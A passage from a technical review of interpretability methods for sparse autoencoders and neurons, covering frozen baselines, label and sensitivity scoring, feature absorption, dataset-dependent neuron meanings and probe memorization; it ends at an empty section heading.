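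In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines got 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, each baseline figure comes from the baseline that did best on that test. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Each frozen baseline in the table uses the same type of random starting direction as in the paper's main results.

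| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across all three layers, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. The other 19 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons, about a third, showed no significant difference (the paper's figure is roughly a quarter). With only three training runs per dictionary, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

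The editing results on the other two layers are weak evidence either way. A dictionary that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail to change the chosen fact but leave the others unchanged. One broken baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on these layers, so they had hardly any advantage for the baselines to match.

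For label scores, the choice of baseline matters even more. A label score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder both train the encoder, so their high label scores could reflect something it learned. Frozen Encoder is the stricter baseline for this score, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.88 in the detailed results.

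The Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions also have more freedom than the name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given concept's direction is practically zero, but their calculation counts only exact matches, and a partial match could be enough for a good score.

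The researchers also tested tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a latent could align with a perpendicular direction by at most 0.31. Probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their main point that these scores don't depend much on learning the right directions.

Some latents in these baselines detect more than single words. Examples from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder include latents for future events and deadlines, measurements, and words for kindness. This makes sense because the network itself was trained. If it represents texts about deadlines with similar activations, even a random direction may pick out many of them. Unlike Heap and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues therefore show how much SAE training adds to a score. Their results don't show that high-scoring latents encode single instances, surface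 forms or dataset quirks.

Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial data with known features to test whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. Each input was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

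All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. Based on the feature frequencies, the most common 7–9% of features account for about 50–59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance with these alone.

Rarity doesn't fully explain these results. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where frozen versions of it remained competitive with the trained one. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, but a separate test with more realistic correlations gave a similar ranking. These results don't show what the unmatched latents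 encode, so they aren't evidence of memorization.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as any new SAE, then comparing them with the SAE on each metric separately. This is more useful than a single pass or fail because each baseline removes a different part of what an SAE learns.

### Judging a single latent

A null model tests a score by comparing groups of latents, so it provides much less information about any single latent. Suppose that 85 of 100 latents from a trained network pass some cutoff, and so do 80 of 100 from a random network. If someone picks a network by coin flip and a latent drawn at random from it passes, the chance that it came from the trained network is 85/165, or 52%. The high score barely helps identify which network the latent came from. But the latent could still be meaningful, since a trained network may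 well use a latent for the word "tasks" in its computation.

Individual scores are also noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored about 250 latents per experiment on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. It measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores due to stable differences between latents. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

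| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

(The figures are for Pythia and Apertus, in that order.)

Drawing new examples was enough to change which latents scored highest. For simulation and detection, the top ten latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Average scores were much steadier. For example, average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A comparison of averages, like that of Heap and colleagues, can therefore be sound even when the scores of single latents aren't. It helps that Heap and colleagues got similar results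 with detection, because their main results use fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues found unreliable under every change they tried.

Testing a latent's effects can provide evidence that label scores miss. Paulo and colleagues propose *intervention scoring*, which turns a latent up while the network generates text and measures how much more likely the latent's label becomes given that text. On Gemma 2 9B, latents from a trained SAE scored differently from those of a randomly initialized SAE. The test also identified latents that label scores miss. One made the network produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. The comparison used a random SAE on a trained network, so it doesn't show how well the test would work on Heap and colleagues' random networks.

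Memorization is harder to detect with any of these null models. An SAE trained on a random network's activations could still memorize a sentence from its own training data, so Heap and colleagues' comparison accounts for memorization by the SAE. But the random network itself is untrained, so it can't have memorized any text. If a trained network has memorized a passage and one latent responds only to that passage, the random network will have no equivalent. The latent would then correctly appear to be something the network learned in training, and a label describing only that passage would give it a high score. Increasing the latent's activation might also make the network output the passage, so the latent could pass the intervention test as well.

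A better null model for this case would be a second network trained on similar text without the passage. If an SAE on that network also had a latent that fired on the passage, memorization of the passage couldn't explain it. Training a second language model for each suspicious latent would take far too much compute, but one extra model could serve for many passages if its developers left them all out of the training data. Probing has a null model for memorization that takes less compute because it keeps the trained network and randomizes the labels.

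## Features that fail on new examples of their own concept

A memorizing unit can get a perfect label score if its label is narrow enough, so a harder test uses new texts that resemble the ones a latent fires on. A latent for a concept should fire on most of them, while a memorizing unit should fire on almost none. The share of these texts that activate the latent is its *sensitivity*. Tian and colleagues automated this test for thousands of latents and found that some with excellent label scores fail it. But their method leaves out the latents most likely to be memorizing units, and a latent can also fail for reasons unrelated to memorization.

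### Writing new texts without a label

Tian and colleagues search 2 million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 places where each latent activates. Ten are the strongest activations, and five are drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They cut each passage down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They then give these snippets, with the activating tokens marked, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini and prompt it to write ten new ones that keep whatever the snippets have in common and vary only what differs among them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the ten new texts that activate it.

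GPT-4.1-mini never receives a label, because when a text written from a label doesn't activate the latent, the flaw could be in either the label or the latent. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt also made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main experiment used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 met the study's conditions, and most of these scored well. But of the 1,347 with an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, but chance can't explain this many low scores. If all 1,347 latents fired on 90% of similar texts, only about two would score 0.5 or lower.

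Eight of the 1,347 latents scored exactly zero. Tian and colleagues suspect the test was flawed for three of these, because the new texts began with the words meant to activate the latent and so gave it no earlier context.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, raters compared single texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing each text's source. They judged 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent and called 79% of them "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They rated all 16 texts written for other latents as unrelated or weakly related. This is good evidence that most of the failed texts were fair tests, but the samples are small, so the true gap between generated and real texts could be around 20 percentage points. The raters also included at least one of the paper's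 authors.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents fire.

### The latents left out

Tian and colleagues test a latent only if they can find 15 activating texts in the 2 million tokens, or 7.5 per million. A latent that responds to one training passage would almost never reach that number, and none of the latents in the rarest Pythia group described earlier would. The sensitivity study therefore can't show how common memorizing units are, and the researchers acknowledge that it misses rare latents.

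A second condition, which removes many more latents, requires that at least 90% of a latent's shortened snippets still activate it. Otherwise, a failure on a new text might only mean that the latent needs more context. Tian and colleagues sampled 2,500 latents from each dictionary to compare widths. For the million-latent dictionaries, the paper lists an average of 2,278 latents before this condition and 485 after it. The minimum of 15 texts therefore seems to have removed about 9% of latents, and the shortening condition 79% of the rest. A latent that fires only near the end of a long stored passage could also fail the second condition.

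The shortening condition also affects the comparison between widths. For a separate set of smaller Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, the paper's appendix reports an average sensitivity of 0.918 at a width of about 4,000 latents and 0.830 at about 65,000, the latter averaged over seven SAE types. Among latents that pass the condition, the averages are 0.984 and 0.981. Nearly all the decline in these dictionaries therefore comes from latents that the main analysis excludes, some of which may only need longer texts.

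A memorizing unit could meet both conditions if its passage is boilerplate that appears in many documents, such as a software license. It would probably also pass the test, because all 15 snippets would be near copies. A language model following the prompt would then write ten more near copies, and the unit would fire on them.

Few of the latents in the study can be memorizing units. When Tian and colleagues compared pairs of activating snippets for the same latent, only 3.7% shared a run of five or more tokens ending at the activating token. If a tenth of the latents had examples that were near copies of each other, the figure would be at least about 10%. The 82 latents with high label scores and low sensitivity therefore mostly fire on varied texts and miss others that look the same to people, rather than memorizing individual examples.

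### Feature absorption

One known cause of such gaps is *feature absorption*, where a more specific latent fires in place of a general one, as in the earlier example of "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the problem and showed that ordinary SAE training rewards it.

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by a unit vector f₁ and the word "short" by a perpendicular unit vector f₂. Since "short" starts with S, its activation is f₁ + f₂. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption.

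| Latent | Direction that activates it | Direction it adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| General ("starts with S") | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific ("short") | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On the word "short", the general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific one has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is perfect for every δ. But the sparsity penalty, the average sum of the two values, is

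p_both (2 − δ) + p_general only,

which is lowest at δ = 1, when the general latent doesn't fire on "short" at all.

For example, if the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, or to about 0.27 if every direction in the dictionary must have length 1. The general latent's recall drops from 1 to 0.8. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this arrangement.

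They then found a real case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. Setting the second latent to zero greatly weakened Gemma's preference for S when Gemma was asked for the word's first letter. This no longer had a significant effect after the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, so the latent for "short" was supplying the information about the letter.

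To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues follow these steps for each letter:

1. Find the latent, or the few latents, that best detect the letter.
2. Collect the words on which none of these latents fires but which a probe trained on the full activations classifies correctly.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
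4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. SAEs with a low L0 also tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, much like unit B, although these latents detect many different words.

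The similarity threshold of 0.025 is weak, because about one in nine random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would exceed it. The metric therefore relies mainly on its other requirement, that the latent affect the model's answer. It also undercounts absorption, because it misses words that several latents absorb together and words on which the general latent still fires weakly. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later position in the text. Karvonen and colleagues extended the metric to all layers and to partial and shared absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that their version measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction, instead of the effect of removing the latent. This makes the metric more widely applicable,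 but it no longer provides direct evidence that the model uses the latent.

### Telling absorption from memorization

Absorption and memorization both produce a latent whose activating examples look right and whose misses are hard to predict. Testing the latent on new sentences can distinguish the two. A latent for words starting with "s" that has absorbed exceptions should still fire on "sand" and "silver" in new sentences, and should still miss "short" in any sentence. A memorizing latent depends on the stored passage, so it should not fire when its activating words appear in new sentences.

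A second check is to examine the inputs a latent misses. In absorption, another latent fires on these inputs and supplies the missing direction, and removing that latent changes the model's answer. If a probe finds the concept in the missed inputs but no other latent meets these conditions, absorption is a poor explanation. This check requires a concept chosen in advance and enough examples of it to train a probe.

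Finding absorption doesn't rule out memorization elsewhere in the dictionary. The calculation above requires only that the specific feature always occurs with the general one, and the specific feature could be a single stored sentence about a dog. A latent for that sentence could absorb the "dog" direction, so the general dog latent would not fire on it. The benefit would be tiny unless the sentence were very common in the SAE's training data.

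Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries and, at a given width, in dictionaries with a lower L0. Absorption is more common in both, so it probably accounts for some of their low scores. But a latent that misses an arbitrary 5% of its concept would still have a sensitivity of about 0.95. For absorption to push sensitivity down to 0.2, more specific latents would have to fire in place of the general one on most of the examples that GPT-4.1-mini generates.

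### Latents that barely make the cut

Huang and colleagues used the paraphrase test described earlier to identify another cause in TopK SAEs, which score every latent on each input and keep only the k highest. A latent ranked just above the cutoff can lose its place when new wording changes the scores slightly, even if the network's representation of the meaning hardly changes. In one case, where k was 128, a latent ranked 128th on the original text fell to 155th on the paraphrase and stopped firing. Among active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% stopped firing on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

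They trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k to find out what made the problem worse. The average sensitivity of rarer latents fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, but varied by only about two percentage points across widths. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity rose with the number of active latents and fell with width. The studies used different language models and very different dictionary sizes, and one tested paraphrases of a single text while the other tested new texts on the same theme. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

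Huang and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding a training penalty. It applies when a latent is active on a text but, on a paraphrase of that text, doesn't clearly outrank the latents just below the cutoff. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rarer latents from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used to design it, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The gain was much smaller on one other model, and there was none on Gemma-2-9B.

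Their averages exclude latents that fire on fewer than 0.5% of inputs. A latent for one training example would fire far less often than that, so these averages, like the other study's, would not cover it.

### Spotting the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose also wanted to test latents without labels, but their method uses existing texts. In *intruder detection*, a judge, either a person or a language model, reads five 32-token snippets. Four activate the latent, and one, the intruder, activates only other latents. The score is how often the judge picks out the intruder, and random guessing would score 20%.

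People found the intruder 64% of the time on 105 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents. The scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, so a language model can do most of the judging.

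A latent that memorizes a passage would score extremely well on this test if the passage appears at least four times in the data, because the unrelated snippet is easiest to spot when the other four are near copies of each other. All five snippets come from the SAE's own training text, so the test doesn't measure whether the latent fires on anything new. A latent that activates on only one text can't be tested this way, because the test needs four.

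Paulo and Belrose also propose a version that needs less compute, *example embedding scoring*. A small network turns each snippet into an embedding, and the score measures whether a latent's activating snippets are closer to each other than to other snippets. The score correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.78, about as well as a language model's intruder scores did. Near copies have almost identical embeddings, so the score rewards memorization for the same reason the MonoSemanticity score for images does.

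Anthropic's "sort eval", described on its Transformer Circuits Thread, uses the texts that activate a latent most strongly to predict which other texts activate it. This tests whether the strongest examples are representative. But the other texts come from the same dataset, so a latent for a repeated passage would be highly predictable.

### Writing new inputs from a label

Other tests use a generative model to produce inputs that fit a latent's label. In EleutherAI's version, a language model writes ten texts from the label, and the score is the number that activate the latent. For many of the 300 GPT-2 labels EleutherAI tested, none of the texts did. EleutherAI warns that the test can also make an overly broad label look correct. If a latent responds only to "don't stop" but is labeled "stop", the model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop".

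A memorizing unit fails this kind of test if its label is even slightly general, like the earlier one about the lighthouse keeper, because the unit won't fire on new stories that fit the label. But if the label quotes the stored sentence, the model writing the test sentences can copy the quotation, and the unit passes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reduces this risk with a prompt for varied sentences that cover different aspects of the label, although there is little to vary when the label is a quotation.

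Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined this approach with scores from existing text. Their *clarity* score is |2·AUROC − 1|, where the AUROC compares the latent's activations on texts written from the label with those on random texts. A score of 0 means no difference. (The printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a latent that never fired would get either a perfect 1 or 0/0, depending on how one reads the denominator. The many low scores they report suggest that their software treats ties differently.)

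For the other two scores, a language model rates how clearly existing texts express the label. *Responsiveness* measures whether texts that express the label activate the latent more strongly than texts that don't, and *purity* measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that express it. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random latents from each of two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using their own labels and labels from Neuronpedia, a public website.

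| Labels | Latents in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Of the three metrics, only clarity uses new texts, and it fell most as the dictionary grew. A cluster of latents also had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues blame imprecise labels. One latent responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled just "belt", so most texts written from the label didn't activate it.

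A memorizing unit with a general label would have the same combination of scores, because its few strong activations would fit the label and it would not fire on new texts. The scores alone can't distinguish a bad label from a latent that doesn't generalize. One way to check is to write new texts from examples instead of the label, as Tian and colleagues do. Most of the Gemma latents they tested did well without labels, which suggests that labels cause much of the low clarity. However, they tested a different layer and had already excluded most latents.

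For image models, the *CoSy* (2024) benchmark compares a neuron's activations on pictures generated from its label with its activations on control pictures. *LINE* (2026), which uses CoSy to evaluate its own labels, describes the benchmark's two scores. One is the AUROC, and the other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. A neuron that stored one photograph would usually be at chance on the first, as explained earlier, and should get about zero on the second. As with text, both scores depend on the neuron and its label together.

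### Searching real text for the concept

Generated texts may not cover all the ways a concept appears. Anthropic researchers tried to avoid this by searching existing text, in work reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to concepts that the company had earlier used to showcase latents in a larger Claude model. They then checked whether those latents fired on snippets rated 9 or 10.

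The showcased latents mostly did not fire on new examples of their concepts. For example, the latent for brain sciences never fired in a passage about the growth of nerve fibers after an injury. For popular tourist attractions, a different latent fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, but it responded to descriptions of the attractions' history. Other latents often fired where the showcased ones did not, including one that tended to fire very near the word "brain". The researchers suggest that several latents may represent a broad topic together, each covering part of it. The showcased latents do respond to many different texts, so their failures are evidence that their labels were too broad, not that they memorized examples.

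This method would expose a memorizing unit with a general label, because the search would turn up many relevant snippets on which the unit didn't fire. But it only works if the concept is common in the text. The researchers had also planned to test their latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but even 160,000 snippets contained too few mentions of the bridge to measure the latent's sensitivity.

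## Neurons whose apparent meaning changes with the dataset

Most of the tests in the previous section look for misses on text similar to a unit's own examples. A unit can pass those tests and still seem to mean something quite different in another dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the first careful account of this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron.

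In the Quora data, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 included questions about what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, they included historical statements beginning with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Someone with only the Quora data could reasonably have labeled the neuron "questions about songs". That label fits many sentences but only in one dataset, so it describes a quirk of that dataset.

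To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three sentences shared. Each set held a neuron's ten most activating sentences from one dataset, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two people read each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern |
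|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is little evidence that BERT uses that neuron for anything specific. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. If the annotators saw each neuron on all four datasets, though, the 25 sets would cover only about six neurons.

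### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, the first being that each dataset covers its own region of activation space. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from.

The second is that nearby points in this space tend to have similar meanings. A simplified calculation shows how these two causes work together. Suppose a dataset consists of tight clusters of similar sentences. A sentence's activations are then x = μ + e, where μ is the center of its cluster and e is a small difference. Its activation along a direction v is

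v·x = v·μ + v·e.

If cluster centers vary much more along a direction v than sentences do within each cluster, the top ten sentences will mostly come from the cluster whose center lies farthest along v. They will resemble each other because they share a cluster, and this will happen for almost any v. Another dataset has different clusters, so its top ten sentences for the same v will have a different theme.

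To test this, the researchers compared each top sentence's similarity to its ten nearest neighbors with the similarities among the top sentences. The overlap between the two distributions, measured as intersection over union, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that the patterns come mainly from local clusters. The difference supports a role for clusters, but 0.026 is so low on a scale from 0 to 1 that "mainly" seems too strong.

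A few unusual sentences also recur across many neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But removing these sentences did not solve the problem.

The third cause is that people see patterns too readily. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and the number of patterns found per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across the six annotators.

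### Directions that hold everywhere

Some of BERT's directions do keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways for the model to represent a concept:

- A *global* concept becomes more common as one moves along some direction, from any starting point.
- A *dataset-level* concept does the same, but only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A *local* concept forms a cluster, and no direction leads steadily toward more of it.

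Top-ten lists can't separate these cases, so the researchers looked at the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the count rises or falls at every step, the neuron tracks that word in that dataset. Five counts in random order would show this pattern 2 times in 120, or 1.7% of the time.

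Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairings passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four datasets. The chance rate of 1.7% is for a single dataset, so it isn't the baseline for the 1.9%. In 1.6% of pairings, the count moved in the same direction in all four datasets. If the datasets had nothing in common, the single-dataset rates would produce only about 0.06%. BERT therefore has some global directions, but far more that hold in only one or two datasets.

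The quotation mark passed the test most often, followed by the words "can", "is" and "are". The best evidence for global directions therefore concerns common surface forms and grammar. The design made this likely by including only words that appeared at least 100 times in every dataset, which excluded most specialist vocabulary.

### Latents outside their training data

SAE latents might seem less vulnerable, since training encourages each one to stay at zero on most inputs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, offers a way to check whether a dictionary still suits the data. Dorrell derives conditions that the latents must meet if no small change to them could lower the training loss. For two latents, call them the parent and the child, the main condition is

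1 − cos θ ≤ (child's highest activation while the parent is off) / (child's average activation),

where θ is the angle between their directions. If the child never fires without the parent, the right side is zero, and the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. For example, a dictionary can't be optimal if it has a latent for all dogs and another for Labradors that fires only when the first does. Feature absorption removes the violation by making the dog latent skip Labradors.

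Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on GPT-2's activations on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. None of the 14 million pairs among the 3,700 most active latents violated the condition on that kind of text. No pairs violated it on English Wikipedia or two other mostly English collections either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

One latent fired on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it fired so widely that latents for English grammar, such as one for "as" and "like", fired only when it did. On English text, those grammar latents almost always fired without it. Another latent fired on islands and beaches in web text, but in Python code it fired inside nested indentation. The label "islands and beaches" could score very well on web text and be useless for code.

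Violations are more informative than passes. A child that fires at a constant strength on 0.5% of tokens has an average activation 200 times lower than its peak, while the left side of the condition is never more than 2, so a single token on which the child fires without the parent is enough to pass. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and they don't measure meaning. A big enough dictionary of stored examples would pass on its own training data because, as explained earlier, it minimizes the training loss.

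### Dictionaries trained on different text

Training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, but one used web text and the other used conversations with chatbots. Each explained about 81% of the variance in activations on its own kind of text and 74–75% on the other kind.

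The difference is larger for one concept than these averages show. Kissane and colleagues took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, a direction linked to refusal, and tried to reconstruct it from a few latents. A single latent from the conversation SAE did better than 32 from the web SAE. The conversation SAE had a latent that fired at the end of harmful requests, while the closest one in the web SAE fired on words such as "bomb". They suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the SAE to learn a separate latent for them. This fits their data, but they trained only one SAE on each dataset.

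Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more general version of this explanation. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE recovers the features most common in its training data. Two SAEs trained on different text should then share the features common in both. The researchers tested this on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings, using SAEs with 16,384 latents and five different selections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across datasets with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Features common in both datasets were more likely to match, as predicted.

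Matches between dictionaries trained on separate text are useful evidence against memorization. Unmatched latents are harder to interpret, because some may stand for concepts that are common in only one dataset, while others may differ by accident of training. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), two SAEs started from identical weights and saw their training data in different orders. After training, only 30% of latents had a match at a strict similarity threshold of 0.9. Low overlap between dictionaries trained on different datasets is therefore weak evidence that the latents depend on the content of the data.

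### Scoring a unit on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on more than one dataset. This would show that the labels "questions about songs" and "islands and beaches" depend on the dataset.

Resampling one dataset is a poor substitute for testing on different ones. The bootstrap method of Yan and colleagues, described earlier, is meant to show whether a label is stable across datasets, but it draws every new dataset from the same original. They give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that is labeled as detecting cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to one hospital's markings. If the markings and the cloudy areas always occur together in that hospital's images, resampling those images will produce the same wrong label every time.

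Using a mixed dataset helps somewhat. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next word, using the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. Each set of top examples came from at least two of these. The paper argues that this makes consistent behavior more meaningful, but acknowledges that a neuron could still respond most strongly in only one kind of text. Two sources also don't guarantee much variety, since both might be ordinary English prose.

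A wrong reading of the results could also eliminate good units. A new dataset can give four outcomes:

| | Unit fires | Unit doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | Supports the label | Counts against the label |
| Concept absent | Counts against the label | Tells us almost nothing |

A rule that a unit must fire in several datasets would reject any unit that fires in only one. A latent for indentation in code, for example, would fail on novels because they contain no code. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) adds a second SAE to an existing one to capture what the first misses in a specialist field, such as United Nations debates. On a two-dimensional map, the new latents are clearly separate from the general ones. Many of them would probably fail the rule, including any that represent real concepts in their field.

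A unit's inactivity is also weak evidence that it detects a concept well. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that a latent can correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs and still detect its concept poorly on familiar ones.

It is harder to tell when an ordinary neuron is inactive, because every dataset has ten top-activating sentences even if the neuron barely responds to any of them. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any top sentence from the other. Some of the apparent changes in meaning may therefore come from comparing strong responses with weak ones. Using the same activation threshold for every dataset would reduce this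 problem.

A fairer test for a specialist concept would use other sources from the same field, such as X-rays from a second hospital or code from other projects. For a concept that should apply more widely, researchers can choose the concept first and then vary the dataset. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, did this for "answerability", a model's ability to recognize questions it can answer. They tested latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 on varied datasets, some of which they built.

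Testing on several datasets does little to expose units that respond to surface forms. A latent that fires on every "the" will do so in novels, encyclopedias and Quora questions, so its label will be correct in all of them. If a latent for the word "doctor" is mislabeled "medicine", that label may also pass wherever medical texts use the word. Exposing the mistake requires medical texts without the word "doctor", which a new dataset may not contain.

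## Probes that memorize words, and control tasks

A probe can learn words instead of a concept more easily than a latent can, because it is trained on labeled examples. Someone training a probe for nouns gives it the network's activations for thousands of words that people have labeled. The probe can find something the activations for nouns have in common, or it can recognize individual words and store a label for each. In the second case, the labels are stored in the probe, and the network only has to represent which word it is reading.

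### How many labels a linear probe can store

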